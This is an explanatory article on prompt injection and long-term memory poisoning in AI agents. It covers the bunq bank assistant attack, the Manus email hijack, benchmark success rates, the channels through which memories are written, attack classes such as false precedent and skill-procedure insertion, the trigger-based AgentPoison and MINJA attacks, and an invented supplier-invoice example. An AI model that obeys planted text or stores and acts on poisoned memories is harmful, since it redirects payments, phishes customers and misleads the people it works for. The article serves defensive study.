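# Memory injection and prompt poisoning attacks on AI agents, and who is responsible for what a compromised agent does

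## What goes into an AI agent's context and memory, and who controls each part?

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools (a web browser, an email account, a code editor, a payment system) and takes several steps towards a goal. The model itself only reads and writes text; ordinary software around it turns some of its output into actions. The model's context is all the text it reads before producing its next output. Any text in the context can affect what the agent does, whoever wrote it.

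In a prompt injection, loosely called "prompt poisoning", someone with no authority over an agent plants text that the model obeys as an instruction. In memory poisoning, or memory injection, an attacker gets false or hostile content into the notes that an agent keeps between sessions, so the harm may follow weeks later. These attacks work because a model receives instructions and other text as a single sequence, with no firm boundary between them. When a hijacked agent leaks a file or sends money to a stranger, several people have usually contributed, and finding out who controlled what requires looking at how the agent's context is put together.

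### One pass through the loop

Suppose a shop runs an agent that handles returns, and a customer writes that she wants to send back a kettle. The shop's software assembles a context from the shop's standing instructions (the system prompt), a list of available tools and the customer's message, and sends it to the model. The model outputs either a reply to the customer or a request to use a tool, such as a query to the order database. The software, not the model, runs the query, adds the result to the end of the context and sends the whole context back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool.

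*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. One user message can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Each new prompt begins with the previous one, word for word, and Codex sends the full history with every request, mainly so that OpenAI's servers don't have to store it. A web page that the agent opened at its third step is therefore still in the prompt at its thirtieth.

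A model's context is limited by its context window, the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it can handle in one pass. When a conversation passes a set length, Codex compacts it, replacing the long record with a shorter list of items that the agent continues from. In an early version, the model wrote a summary in ordinary prose. Bolin explains that in the newer version, the list includes an encrypted item that preserves the model's understanding of the conversation. The person running Codex therefore cannot read part of what the agent now relies on.

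### Who writes which part

In a Codex session, little of the context comes from the person typing. The prompt can hold seven other items before the typed request. OpenAI's server controls the content of the opening system message. The Codex software on the user's machine supplies the list of tools, the general instructions and a note on which files and network connections the agent may use. The prompt then includes optional instructions from a settings file, further instructions that Codex gathers from several places, and a short description of the folder the agent is working in.

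Outsiders can write parts of the list of tools. Users connect extra tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking outside services to agents. Whoever runs the service supplies the tool descriptions, and the service can change its list of tools in the middle of a session. The limits that Codex places on its own command-line tool do not cover MCP tools, so their suppliers have to enforce their own restrictions.

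| Part of the context | Who normally writes it | How other people's words get in |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in system message | The company that trained the model | Rarely, if at all |
| System prompt and instruction files | The company or person running the agent | Colleagues can edit shared files |
| Tool descriptions | The maker of each tool | An outside service can change its own description |
| The user's request | The user | The user pastes or forwards someone else's text |
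| Tool results and retrieved documents | Authors of web pages, emails, files and database entries | Anyone who can publish a page or send an email |
| The model's earlier outputs | The model | They repeat or paraphrase any of the above |
| Stored memories | The model, a separate program or the user | They carry over text from earlier sessions |

The companies that train models have rules about how much weight each part should carry. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, gives each message authority according to its role. OpenAI's own rules come first, then the instructions of the customer who built the application (whom OpenAI calls the "developer"), then those of the user. Tool results, quoted passages and the model's own earlier messages have no authority. Anthropic takes much the same approach in its document about the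 character it wants Claude to have. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should treat them as information about the email and follow the instructions of the people it works for.

These are statements of intent, and OpenAI concedes that its production models do not yet fully match its specification. Even a model that followed the ranking perfectly would still have trouble, because a role records where text sits in the conversation, which doesn't always show who wrote it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes in an article on productivity whose last line asks for a search of the user's mailbox. The line has the user's rank because it is inside the user's message, but a stranger may have written it. In another example, a user tells the agent to follow the instructions on a company wiki page that an intruder has altered. The user has given the page some authority,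 so the model can't simply ignore instructions in tool results. In both cases, OpenAI says the model should notice the oddity and ask before acting, which relies heavily on the model's judgement.

### Long-term memory

An agent loses the contents of its context at the end of a session unless something saves them to long-term memory. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, define a memory system as a triple (S, W, R). S is the store, W is a write function that uses the current context to update the store, and R is a retrieval function that takes a query and returns some of the stored entries.

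One classification divides an agent's memory into three kinds. Factual memory holds statements about the user or the world, such as a shop's thirty-day return window or a customer's preference for a refund to her card. Experience memory holds records of past tasks and how they turned out, such as an earlier return that went through without the original box. Procedural memory holds reusable sequences of steps, such as checking an order, issuing a label and paying the refund. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) also uses customer returns as its example. It calls the three kinds semantic, episodic and procedural memory, and adds working memory for whatever is currently in the context. Dash and colleagues consider procedures the most consequential kind to tamper with, because the agent carries them out but only consults facts.

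One kind of memory can also be built from another. A program can condense many records of individual returns into a general rule, and *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* calls this step fragile and hard to validate, whether it relies on hand-written rules or on periodic summaries by a model.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, put the two steps into equations that are worth a moment. Let a user's input be U = (q, d), where q is the request and d is any document that comes with it. If M is the store before the session, the store afterwards is

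M′ = M ∪ W(U, M),

that is, the old entries plus whatever the write step has taken from the input. In a later session, with a new input U′, the model's response is

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′)),

where G stands for the model generating text from the new input and the memories that retrieval has picked out. The document d appears nowhere in the second line. If a note came from d, the model that later relies on the note does not have d in front of it, and neither does a person who reads the later conversation. Only provenance, a record of where a piece of text came from and how it entered the system, would connect the two, and according to Dash and colleagues current agents have no robust way of keeping one.

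### Who writes the notes, and when the agent reads them

Agent systems save memories in two main ways. In one, the model saves notes by calling a memory tool during the conversation. Pulipaka and colleagues give ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as examples. In the other, a separate program monitors the conversation and selects what to keep, and the model that talks to the user has no control over the selection.

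Mem0, a memory product that other companies can add to their agents, uses the separate design. The paper *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. After each exchange, a language model receives the new pair of messages, a running summary of the conversation and, in the paper's tests, the ten previous messages, and extracts candidate facts. For each candidate, the program finds the ten most similar entries in the store using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. The model then chooses to add the fact, update an existing entry, delete an entry that the new fact contradicts, or do nothing. The union sign in the equation above is therefore a simplification, since a new statement can also remove an old one. In the paper's own tests on ten long conversations, Mem0 used over 90% fewer tokens than feeding in the whole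 history each time, and cut the 95th-percentile response time by 91%.

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's memory in April 2024, the model wrote notes only during a chat, usually on a strong cue such as a request to remember a trip. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes its successor, a background process that builds up a picture of the user from many past chats without being asked. OpenAI introduced a first version in 2025 to supplement the saved notes, and in 2026 made a stronger version the basis of ChatGPT's memory. Memory also draws on a wider range of sources than before. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, these can include past chats, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, which contains messages written by other people. The sources available depend on the user's plan and region. Users can inspect and correct a summary of their memory, and a list of sources may appear under a reply,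 but OpenAI warns that the list may not show everything that shaped the response. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it.

Agents also differ in which stored memories they load. Mem0 retrieves only the entries that resemble the current query, so a note about shipping addresses may go unused until someone asks about shipping. Other agents load their notes every time. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, begins each session by reading instruction files written by people and notes written by Claude, up to the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*. A bad line near the top of the notes is therefore present in every session on the project. Some of the instruction files are stored with a project's shared code, so anyone with permission to change the code can change what the agent reads at the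 start of a session. Anthropic says that Claude treats both the files and the notes as context, and that an organisation wanting to rule out an action must block it in the settings, which the software enforces regardless of the model's output.

### The parties

Disputes over hijacked agents involve four parties. The developer trains the model and offers it to others. The operator, which laws often call the "deployer", sets up and runs the agent and chooses its instructions, tools and permissions. The user is the person the agent works for. The attacker plants the text that hijacks the agent.

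One company or person can hold two of these roles at once. In ChatGPT, OpenAI is both developer and operator, and a programmer who builds a Claude application for private use is both operator and user. Anthropic says Claude should treat a party according to its role in the conversation, whatever kind of entity it is, so an Anthropic employee who writes a system prompt counts as an operator. Agents can also hold these roles towards one another. When one instance of Claude hands out tasks to others, it acts as their operator or user, and what they send back counts only as information. The list of four leaves out some other suppliers. For example, a shop that adds Mem0 to its agent relies on that supplier's software to select which of the customers' words the agent will see again.

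Most of the attacks described below assume an attacker with limited access. In the setup used by Dash and colleagues, the attacker can only put text into a web page, email, document or tool result that the agent will come across in its normal work. The attacker cannot read or edit the memory store, change the system prompt, write as the user or see the model's reasoning. Some earlier studies gave the attacker direct access to the memory, which Dash and colleagues argue limits how far those studies' results apply to real deployments.

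### Three meanings of "responsible"

In the shop example, a customer attaches a PDF to a return request. The PDF contains a hidden instruction to redirect refunds, and the agent sends the next three to a stranger's account. Who is responsible for those refunds?

Responsibility here covers at least three questions. The first is whose actions caused the output. Somebody wrote the hidden line, the shop connected the agent to its payment system, the developer trained a model that follows such lines, and the model produced the payment request. All of these were needed. The second is who is to blame, meaning who fell short of what one could fairly expect of them. The writer of the line certainly did, if the planting was deliberate. The shop may have, if it let the agent pay out large sums with no human check. A customer who merely forwarded somebody else's PDF probably did not, though the attack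 would have failed without her. The third is who is liable, meaning who has a legal duty to pay for the harm or face a penalty for it. The law or a contract can make a party liable even if it did little wrong, while an attacker nobody can find pays nothing.

The companies' own documents use the word "responsibility" loosely, which shows why the distinction matters. Anthropic calls itself "ultimately responsible" for Claude and, a few lines later, says that operators who accept its usage policies "take on responsibility" for ensuring appropriate use on their platforms. These statements are consistent if the first is about who shaped the model and the second is about who must supervise it in use, but neither establishes who refunds the shop's customers.

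## How can text written by a stranger take control of an agent?

The hidden line in the customer's PDF could redirect the shop's refunds because the model receives its whole context as a single sequence of tokens. Even the labels that mark a passage as a system prompt, a user's message or a tool result are tokens in that sequence. The model then calculates

P(tₙ₊₁ | t₁, t₂, …, tₙ),

the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens so far. The software picks one, adds it to the end and repeats. Nothing in the formula separates orders from material to work on. Training gives a model the habit of putting more weight on text under some labels than under others, and the rankings that OpenAI and Anthropic publish take effect only through that habit. An unusual passage can outweigh it.

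### Direct and indirect injection

David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes prompt injection as a mistake in how people build software, in which they rely on the model to keep their instructions separate from untrusted content. His article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published in December 2025, dates the term to 2022.

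In a direct injection, the attacker types hostile text into the agent. For example, a customer might try to persuade a shop's returns agent to refund a kettle she never bought. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts the text somewhere the agent will read it while working for someone else. Kai Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form in 2023. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate.

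The difference matters when working out who did what. After a direct injection, the attacker is the user, and the operator may well have an account name and a record of the conversation. After an indirect one, the user is usually a victim, and the attacker may never have had any contact with the operator. Indirect attacks also take little effort to spread. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 model gives the example of an attacker who emails hidden instructions to a thousand inboxes without choosing specific victims.

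Developers seem to have made more progress against the direct form. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, attacks on GPT-5.6 rarely succeeded through the chat but succeeded more often through tools and outside content.

### The confused deputy

Programmers knew long before language models that an outsider could trick a trusted program into misusing its permissions. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers there used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. The same directory held the company's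 billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the records.

The customer had no right to change that file but could do so without breaking into anything. In Hardy's analysis, the compiler had authority from two sources, Tymshare and the customer, and no way to specify which one it was using when it opened a file. Hardy finds it awkward to assign blame. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong when Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. Foreseeing that would have required examining every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

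An agent also works for more than one party, with permissions from more than one source. The shop's agent can pay refunds because the shop connected it to the payment system. The stranger who wrote the hidden line has no access to that system but doesn't need it, because the agent makes the payment with the shop's permissions. The payment system receives a valid request from an authorised program. Hardy's point about the extra permission also applies here. An agent that can only look up orders is of little use to a thief, but it becomes much more dangerous once the shop lets it pay refunds, even if its instructions stay the same.

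Hardy's remedy is harder to apply to language models. Tymshare first added a command that let a program state which of its two authorities it was using, but some applications needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities. A capability both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and he had none for the billing records. This works because the compiler wrote statistics and debugging output with separate pieces of code, so each could use the right capability. In a model, the same calculation produces both the refund the customer requested and the one requested in the hidden line. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. He argues that engineers can repair the classical kind, but with a model they can only reduce the risk and limit the damage.

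Some attacks on agents still exploit conventional software flaws, without planting text for the model to misread. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that the firm Manifold Security found a way to make Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, read a user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. Any other extension in the same browser could do it by imitating a mouse click, because the assistant never checked whether the click was real. Flaws like this can be fixed by adding the missing check in ordinary code.

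### A transfer of two cents

Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe an indirect injection from start to finish in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, an account of their own security firm's work. The firm, Blue41, attacked the AI assistant of bunq, an online bank with more than 20 million customers, in a controlled demonstration. It then worked with the bank to confirm that the fixes held.

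The tester, playing the attacker, sent €0.02 to a customer's account and wrote the hostile text in the transfer's description field, where people normally put things like "rent" or "dinner". The attacker then only had to wait until the customer opened the app and asked the assistant for recent transactions. The assistant fetched the records, including that transfer, and passed them to the model as context. The model treated the description as an instruction and produced a phishing message that looked like a genuine request from the bank to confirm the customer's identity again.

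The sender was allowed to write in that field, just as Hardy's customer was allowed to name an output file. The attack relied on the assistant's access to the customer's records, which lets such a message mention real transactions, and on customers' trust in their bank's app. The demonstration ended with the message, and a real customer would still have had to fall for it. If the assistant had permission to make payments, an attack might succeed without deceiving the customer.

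Bunq already had filters. In the firm's illustration, a filter catches a crude injection with high confidence, but the text that worked resembled ordinary transaction data and contained no familiar attack phrases. It became dangerous only when the assistant combined it with the customer's question and the rest of the context. A program that checks each description separately therefore has little evidence of an attack.

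Agents with more powerful tools can do more damage. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* covers a test in which researchers at Salt Labs sent hidden instructions to a mailbox connected to an agent called Manus. In an early attempt, Manus began to follow the instructions, but a security mechanism stopped it and Manus warned the owner. A better-disguised email got code to run on the agent's server before the warning appeared. Salt Labs reported the flaw, and the attack no longer works. The early attempt shows that an injection can take control of the model without causing harm, so the success rate depends on whether testers count control or harm.

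### Why the cure for SQL injection doesn't work here

David C wrote his article because many security professionals assume that prompt injection is a variety of SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack on databases. SQL is the language software uses to send commands to a database. Suppose the shop's website takes the surname a customer types and inserts it into an SQL command that looks up an order. If the customer types SQL instead of a surname, the database may run it. An attacker can copy or change an entire database this way through an ordinary web form.

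The standard fix is the parameterised query. The website sends the command with a placeholder for the surname and supplies the surname separately. The database determines what the command does without looking at the surname, so whatever the customer typed can only be a value to search for.

A language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. Developers can mark outside text as data, train models to give instructions priority over it and run detectors for suspicious passages. David C regards all of these as attempts to impose that separation on the technology. He has least faith in lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways. He concludes that organisations should assume some injections will succeed and restrict what the model can do when that happens. A language model may be a poor choice for an application that can't tolerate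 that risk.

David C's argument is about guarantees, not success rates. Training might bring a model to resist 999 hostile passages in every 1,000, but nobody would know in advance which passage would succeed, and an attacker could keep looking for it. His argument is also limited to models as people build them now. He writes that prompt injection "may never" be fully fixed, and a design that kept instructions and data apart inside the model would answer his main point. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that OpenAI also conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

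His worry about timing doesn't depend on the theory. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when databases were a core part of many websites but few sites had protected themselves. He fears the same will happen as companies add language models to most of their software.

### How often injection succeeds

Current models resist most of the attacks in published tests. One of the main tests comes from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public competitions to hijack agents. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe one of these competitions. The group includes staff from the British and American government institutes that evaluate AI, and from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, whose own products are among those tested. Gray Swan built its benchmark from 1,804 competition attacks that worked well across several models. It set them in 37 scenarios covering coding, other tool use and controlling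 a computer through its screen. The harms include leaking private data, destroying files and sending money.

Anthropic published these results in September 2026. They give the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once in a given number of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
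| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, had an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested the other companies' models through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards, whereas the Claude models ran without their specific protections against injection. A separate filter passed 23% of Fable 5.1's runs to an older model, Opus 4.8, but this made almost no difference, as attacks succeeded in one of the 1,653 runs that Opus 4.8 handled and four of the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 handled.

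These five successes make it possible to see how the numbers fit together. Five in 7,124 runs is a rate of about 0.07%. If p is the chance that one attempt succeeds and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ,

which comes to about 1.0% for p = 0.0007 and k = 15, as in the table. At that rate, a thousand attempts would produce 0.7 successes on average. An attacker who sends one email to a thousand inboxes isn't making independent attempts, though. If the agents all run the same model, a weak email will probably fail nearly everywhere and a strong one may work on a great many of them.

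In an older result, repeated attempts were far from independent. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported on tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. When the model controlled a computer through its screen, without safeguards, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be about 79% after eight attempts. In the tests, it took 200 attempts to reach 78.6%. With safeguards, the figure after 200 attempts was 57.1%. The attacks probably succeeded quickly on some tasks and rarely on others. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts against the same model succeeded.

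Agents are still most vulnerable when they control a computer through the screen. Fable 5.1's attack success rate after 15 attempts was 4.1% in that setting, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in other tool use. A single overall figure hides this difference, and it depends on the version of the test. The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on an earlier version of the Gray Swan benchmark. The same model's rate was 4.8% on the version in the table, which has nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks.

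The attacks in the benchmark are also fixed, and people developed them against other models. Anthropic leaves out of its comparison any model that the competitions targeted, because attackers tailor their attacks to the model they are attacking. The table therefore shows how well a model withstands existing attacks. An adaptive attacker, who redesigns the attack with knowledge of the defence, is a harder test. VentureBeat reported that an adaptive attacker using Gray Swan's Shade tool succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 in coding without safeguards, and 2.09% with them. The model did far worse in a web browser before safeguards. The Decoder reported that 15 fixed attacks from the benchmark succeeded against Opus 4.8 only 5.5% of the time. The comparison is rough because the two tests use different tasks, but one adaptive attempt in coding without safeguards succeeded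 more often than 15 fixed attacks.

Later models have improved on this. Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. This is strong evidence, but it leaves room for rare failures. If one such scenario in a hundred were vulnerable, a test of 129 would still find none about a quarter of the time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from late September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the card. Small models have also become more resistant. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic sells for quick and repetitive work, largely matched the company's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. On the Gray Swan benchmark it was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and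 Opus 5.5, and most of its remaining weakness was in controlling a computer through the screen.

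## How does an attack enter an agent's memory and take effect weeks later?

In the injections described so far, the hostile text was still in the context when it did its damage. The bank's assistant wrote its phishing message in the same session in which it read the transfer description. But if an agent saves something from a hostile page to long-term memory, the saved note can still change what the agent does a month later, after the session has ended and even if the page is gone.

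Pulipaka and colleagues call this "sleeper memory poisoning" and break it into three conditions. Here m is the false memory and d* is a document the attacker has written or altered.

- **Writing:** m ∈ W((q, d*), M). The user makes an ordinary request q that involves the document, and the write step W produces m and adds it to the store.
- **Retrieval:** m ∈ R(U′, M′). In a later session, with a new input U′, the retrieval step R picks m out of the updated store M′.
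- **Use:** the response y = G(U′, R(U′, M′)) serves the attacker's aim and not the user's.

The stored note can paraphrase the attacker's words as long as it keeps their meaning. In this setup, the attacker takes no part in the later session and does not know exactly what the user will ask.

All three conditions have to hold, so the chance of success is a product:

P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved, if written) × P(used, if retrieved).

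Suppose, for illustration, that an agent has a 60% chance of writing a malicious note to memory, a 90% chance of retrieving it in a later related session, and a 50% chance of acting on it once retrieved. The attack then has a 27% chance of working in any one later session. But the agent has to write the note only once, and each related session gives it another chance to do harm. Once stored, the note has a 45% chance of doing harm in each session (0.9 × 0.5), and about a 95% chance of doing harm at least once in five sessions. The true figure would be lower, because this calculation treats the sessions as independent and they are not.

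How long a false note goes unused depends on what the user asks and how the agent loads its memories. In one test by Pulipaka and colleagues, a separate model chose which memories to load. It picked the false memory for at least 90% of requests on a related subject and at most 18% of requests on other subjects. Dash and colleagues compared two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model calls a search tool. Hermes copies its stored memories into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a false note reaches the context without a search and appears where the operator's instructions normally go.

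Making a false memory easier to retrieve can make an agent less likely to store it. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four published attacks against four memory systems. The attacks add wording that resembles the user's likely questions, to help the false memory get retrieved. This wording lowered the average rate at which the systems stored the attacker's claim from 59.4% to 47.3%. The systems also reworded what they stored, which cut retrieval from 93.1% for the original text to 77.9% for the stored version. However, the paper also presents an attack that accounts for all three stages together, and it changed agents' behaviour more often than the earlier attacks did, by 19.1 percentage points.

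### Four ways to write a memory

Dash and colleagues identify four channels through which agents write long-term memories.

| Channel | What triggers the write | Who or what decides the content |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | A passage worded as a request to save something | Whoever wrote the passage |
| Standing policy | Any material that comes in while the agent works | The model, applying a policy in the system prompt |
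| Compaction | The context reaches a size limit, or the session ends | The model, following a prompt for writing summaries |
| Task into procedure | A finished task that looks worth repeating | The model, judging which steps belong in the procedure |

Only the explicit instruction channel lets an attacker choose the stored words directly. The channel is meant for users to ask an agent to remember things, but attackers can exploit it when the model mistakes a sentence on a web page for a user's request. In the other three channels, a model chooses what to store, so the attacker has to supply material that the model is likely to choose.

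Vague standing policies make this easier. OpenClaw's prompt instructed the model to save relevant or important information, which covers almost anything that looks useful. Once the model decides to save an entry, agents typically save it without any further check.

Outsiders can influence when compaction happens, because a long document uses up the available space. Hermes compacts its memory at 2,200 characters, about a page of text. The prompts for writing summaries usually don't ask the model to separate what the user typed from what it read on a web page. For *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex, and in all of them the software inserted the model's summary as a user message. A line from a stranger's email can therefore end up with the authority of the user's own words. They studied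 summaries within one long session, not notes that pass between sessions. In October 2026 OpenAI changed the part of Codex that reviews actions with outside effects so that it treats a summary as the model's words.

Hermes can also turn a finished task into a reusable procedure, which OpenClaw can't do. A new way of working, a recovery from an error or a correction from the user can trigger this. Dash and colleagues classify channels by what triggers the write, not by what the agent stores, so they count a procedure the user asks for as an explicit instruction. Hermes keeps revising a procedure as it uses it, and treats every step that ran without an error as sound. If one step successfully fetches a settings file from an attacker's server, that step survives each revision, and later steps may come to depend on the file.

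### Commands and plausible facts

Dash and colleagues sort attacks on these channels into six classes. Three of them leave signs in the raw text that a filter could pick up:

- **Explicit command insertion** hides a request to remember something in outside material.
- **Conditional command insertion** makes the save depend on the user's next routine reply. Schneider (2026), in *Memory poisoning in AI agents*, explains what the delay achieves. An agent may refuse to save anything while it processes an outside document, but once the user has replied, the save looks like the user's own request. The security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this on Google's Gemini.
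- **Salience-driven compaction poisoning** repeats one claim in several places, so that the model treats it as important when it writes the summary.

The other three contain nothing that looks like an order:

- **Policy-conformant fact injection** presents a false statement as the kind of knowledge that the agent's policy is meant to keep.
- **False precedent insertion** supplies an invented record of a successful task, which the agent later copies.
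- **Skill-procedure insertion** places a hostile step inside an otherwise genuine task, and the agent preserves it in a procedure.

A planted command is out of place in most documents. A delivery schedule has no reason to contain an instruction about an agent's memory, so a filter can flag the sentence without knowing anything about deliveries. A false fact is harder to detect because it fits its surroundings. To recognise that a supplier's bank details are wrong, a filter would need the right ones, which are not in the document. The best ready-made filter that Dash and colleagues tried was PromptArmor, which uses a large language model as a guard. It caught 84% of the attacks with detectable signs and 43% of the others. Retraining a smaller filter, PIGuard, on memory attacks nearly closed the gap between the two groups, but it then caught fewer than half of the attacks in each group.

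Fei and colleagues prove a limit for any system that has only the text to go on. Suppose the system acts on a genuine record with probability p_L and on a forged one with probability p_A. Then

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A).

P_L is the distribution of what the system reads when the record is genuine, and P_A is the distribution when it is forged. The total variation distance, TV, measures how far apart the two are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. If a forger imitates real records well enough to bring TV down to 0.05, a system that acts on 95% of genuine records must also act on at least 90% of forgeries. A better model or prompt doesn't change this, because the system still reads the same text.

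Their experiments show the same difference between commands and facts. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5, summarised sessions in which an agent had read hostile documents. When the documents contained planted instructions, the models flagged them in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's account number or address. In another test, a user asked what a document contained and, after the session had been compacted into a summary, asked the agent to act on the document. A separate program then used the summary to decide which actions the user had authorised. The resulting permissions named the attacker's account or address in 9 of 79 cases when the attacker had planted an instruction, and in 55 of 80 when the attacker had written the same details as plain data, which the models never flagged.

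False facts are not always easier to plant, though. Dash and colleagues found that Hermes stored most of them, but OpenClaw, which saves little to memory, seldom did.

A label showing where an entry came from adds information beyond the text, so it can do better than Fei and colleagues' limit allows, but it doesn't settle whether the entry is true. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) describes a memory system that assigns each entry a trust level according to the channel it arrived on. An entry from an untrusted web page may still be accurate, and one from a trusted channel may be wrong. Even a true statement can do harm if the agent attaches it to the wrong person. In the attack studied in *Is it my preference?* (2026), a correctly identified publisher truthfully describes its own user's preference in a social media post. Another person's agent reads the post and stores it as that person's preference.

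### When users share a memory

So far, the attacker has been an outsider whose text the user's agent happens to read. An attacker can also be one of the agent's users.

Early research assumed that the attacker had more access than that. In *AgentPoison* (2024), Chen, Xiang and colleagues studied an attacker who could insert entries into an agent's memory or knowledge base. This is possible if, for instance, the knowledge base draws on pages that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. The entries were false examples of past tasks, tied to a trigger phrase. The agent worked normally until a request contained the phrase, then retrieved the false examples and imitated them. In tests on driving, question-answering and medical-records agents, the attack needed fewer than one false entry per thousand.

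*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents MINJA, an attack that removes the need for direct access to the memory store. The attacker needs only an ordinary account on an agent whose users share one memory bank. The agents tested save past questions together with the reasoning that answered them. When a new question arrives, the agent retrieves the most similar records and uses them as examples.

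The attacker's questions lead the agent to produce and store a record that pairs an ordinary-looking question with wrong reasoning. In the paper's medical example, the faulty reasoning is that one patient's data is now filed under another patient's number. When somebody else asks for the first patient's prescription, the agent retrieves the record, follows its reasoning and looks up the wrong patient. The agent decides whether to store a record based on the user's feedback, which in this case comes from the attacker.

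MINJA is a direct injection by one user against another, so the operator may still have the attacker's account name. The attack needs a memory that users share, although Dong and colleagues note that an attacker could get around separate memories by taking over the victim's account. It also needs the agent to store the exchange more or less as it happened.

In *MemPoison*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that many memory systems extract a few facts, discard the rest and reword what they keep, which defeats much of the earlier work on attacks. Their own attack survives this processing and requires only conversation with the agent. They also describe products that now share memory by design. Claude Tag, Anthropic's assistant for teams on the workplace chat service Slack, runs one agent for everybody in a channel and builds up context from what happens there. In such a system, any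 member, or anyone who takes over a member's account, can influence the answers that other members get.

False memories can also spread between agents through messages, shared stores, and files that one agent writes and another reads, according to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026). In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Cisco researcher Idan Habler describes a poisoned entry moving from one user's chat to another's, or to a secondary agent working in the background. An agent that reads another agent's memory takes on whatever errors it contains, and nothing in the entry shows that the other agent was compromised.

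### A supplier's invoice, five weeks later

An invented example shows how the stages fit together. A small candle company uses a purchasing assistant that can browse the web, read the invoices mailbox and make payments. Under its system prompt, it must pay approved invoices of up to £2,000 and send all others to the finance director. It also has a standing policy of saving useful facts about suppliers.

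On 3 March the office manager asks the assistant to compare three suppliers of cardboard boxes. An attacker has broken into one supplier's website and added a sentence to its trade terms saying that invoices for repeat orders are pre-approved. The assistant opens the page, and for now the page's full text is in its context. The manager sees an accurate comparison of prices and delivery times. She could find the added sentence by opening the page herself, but it looks like ordinary small print.

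Before the session ends, the assistant saves the note "This supplier's invoices are pre-approved." The manager may see a brief message that the assistant has saved something. Gemini shows such messages, but Schneider observes that users rarely notice them. If a separate program writes the notes after the conversation, the manager may see nothing. The memory store now contains one reworded sentence from the page, without the web address or the date.

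The note also means something different from the original. On the page, a supplier was making a claim about its own invoices, though it cannot approve a customer's payments. In the agent's memory, the sentence reads like a decision by the candle company. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes three changes that can make a claim look more established than it is, and all three happened here. The note lost its source, turned a claim into a settled fact and widened its scope from repeat orders to every invoice. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked six models to write helpful memories, without asking them to keep track of sources. On tasks adapted from a standard set of agent tests, the models made outside content look like the user's own history, workflow or confirmation at least 96% of the time.

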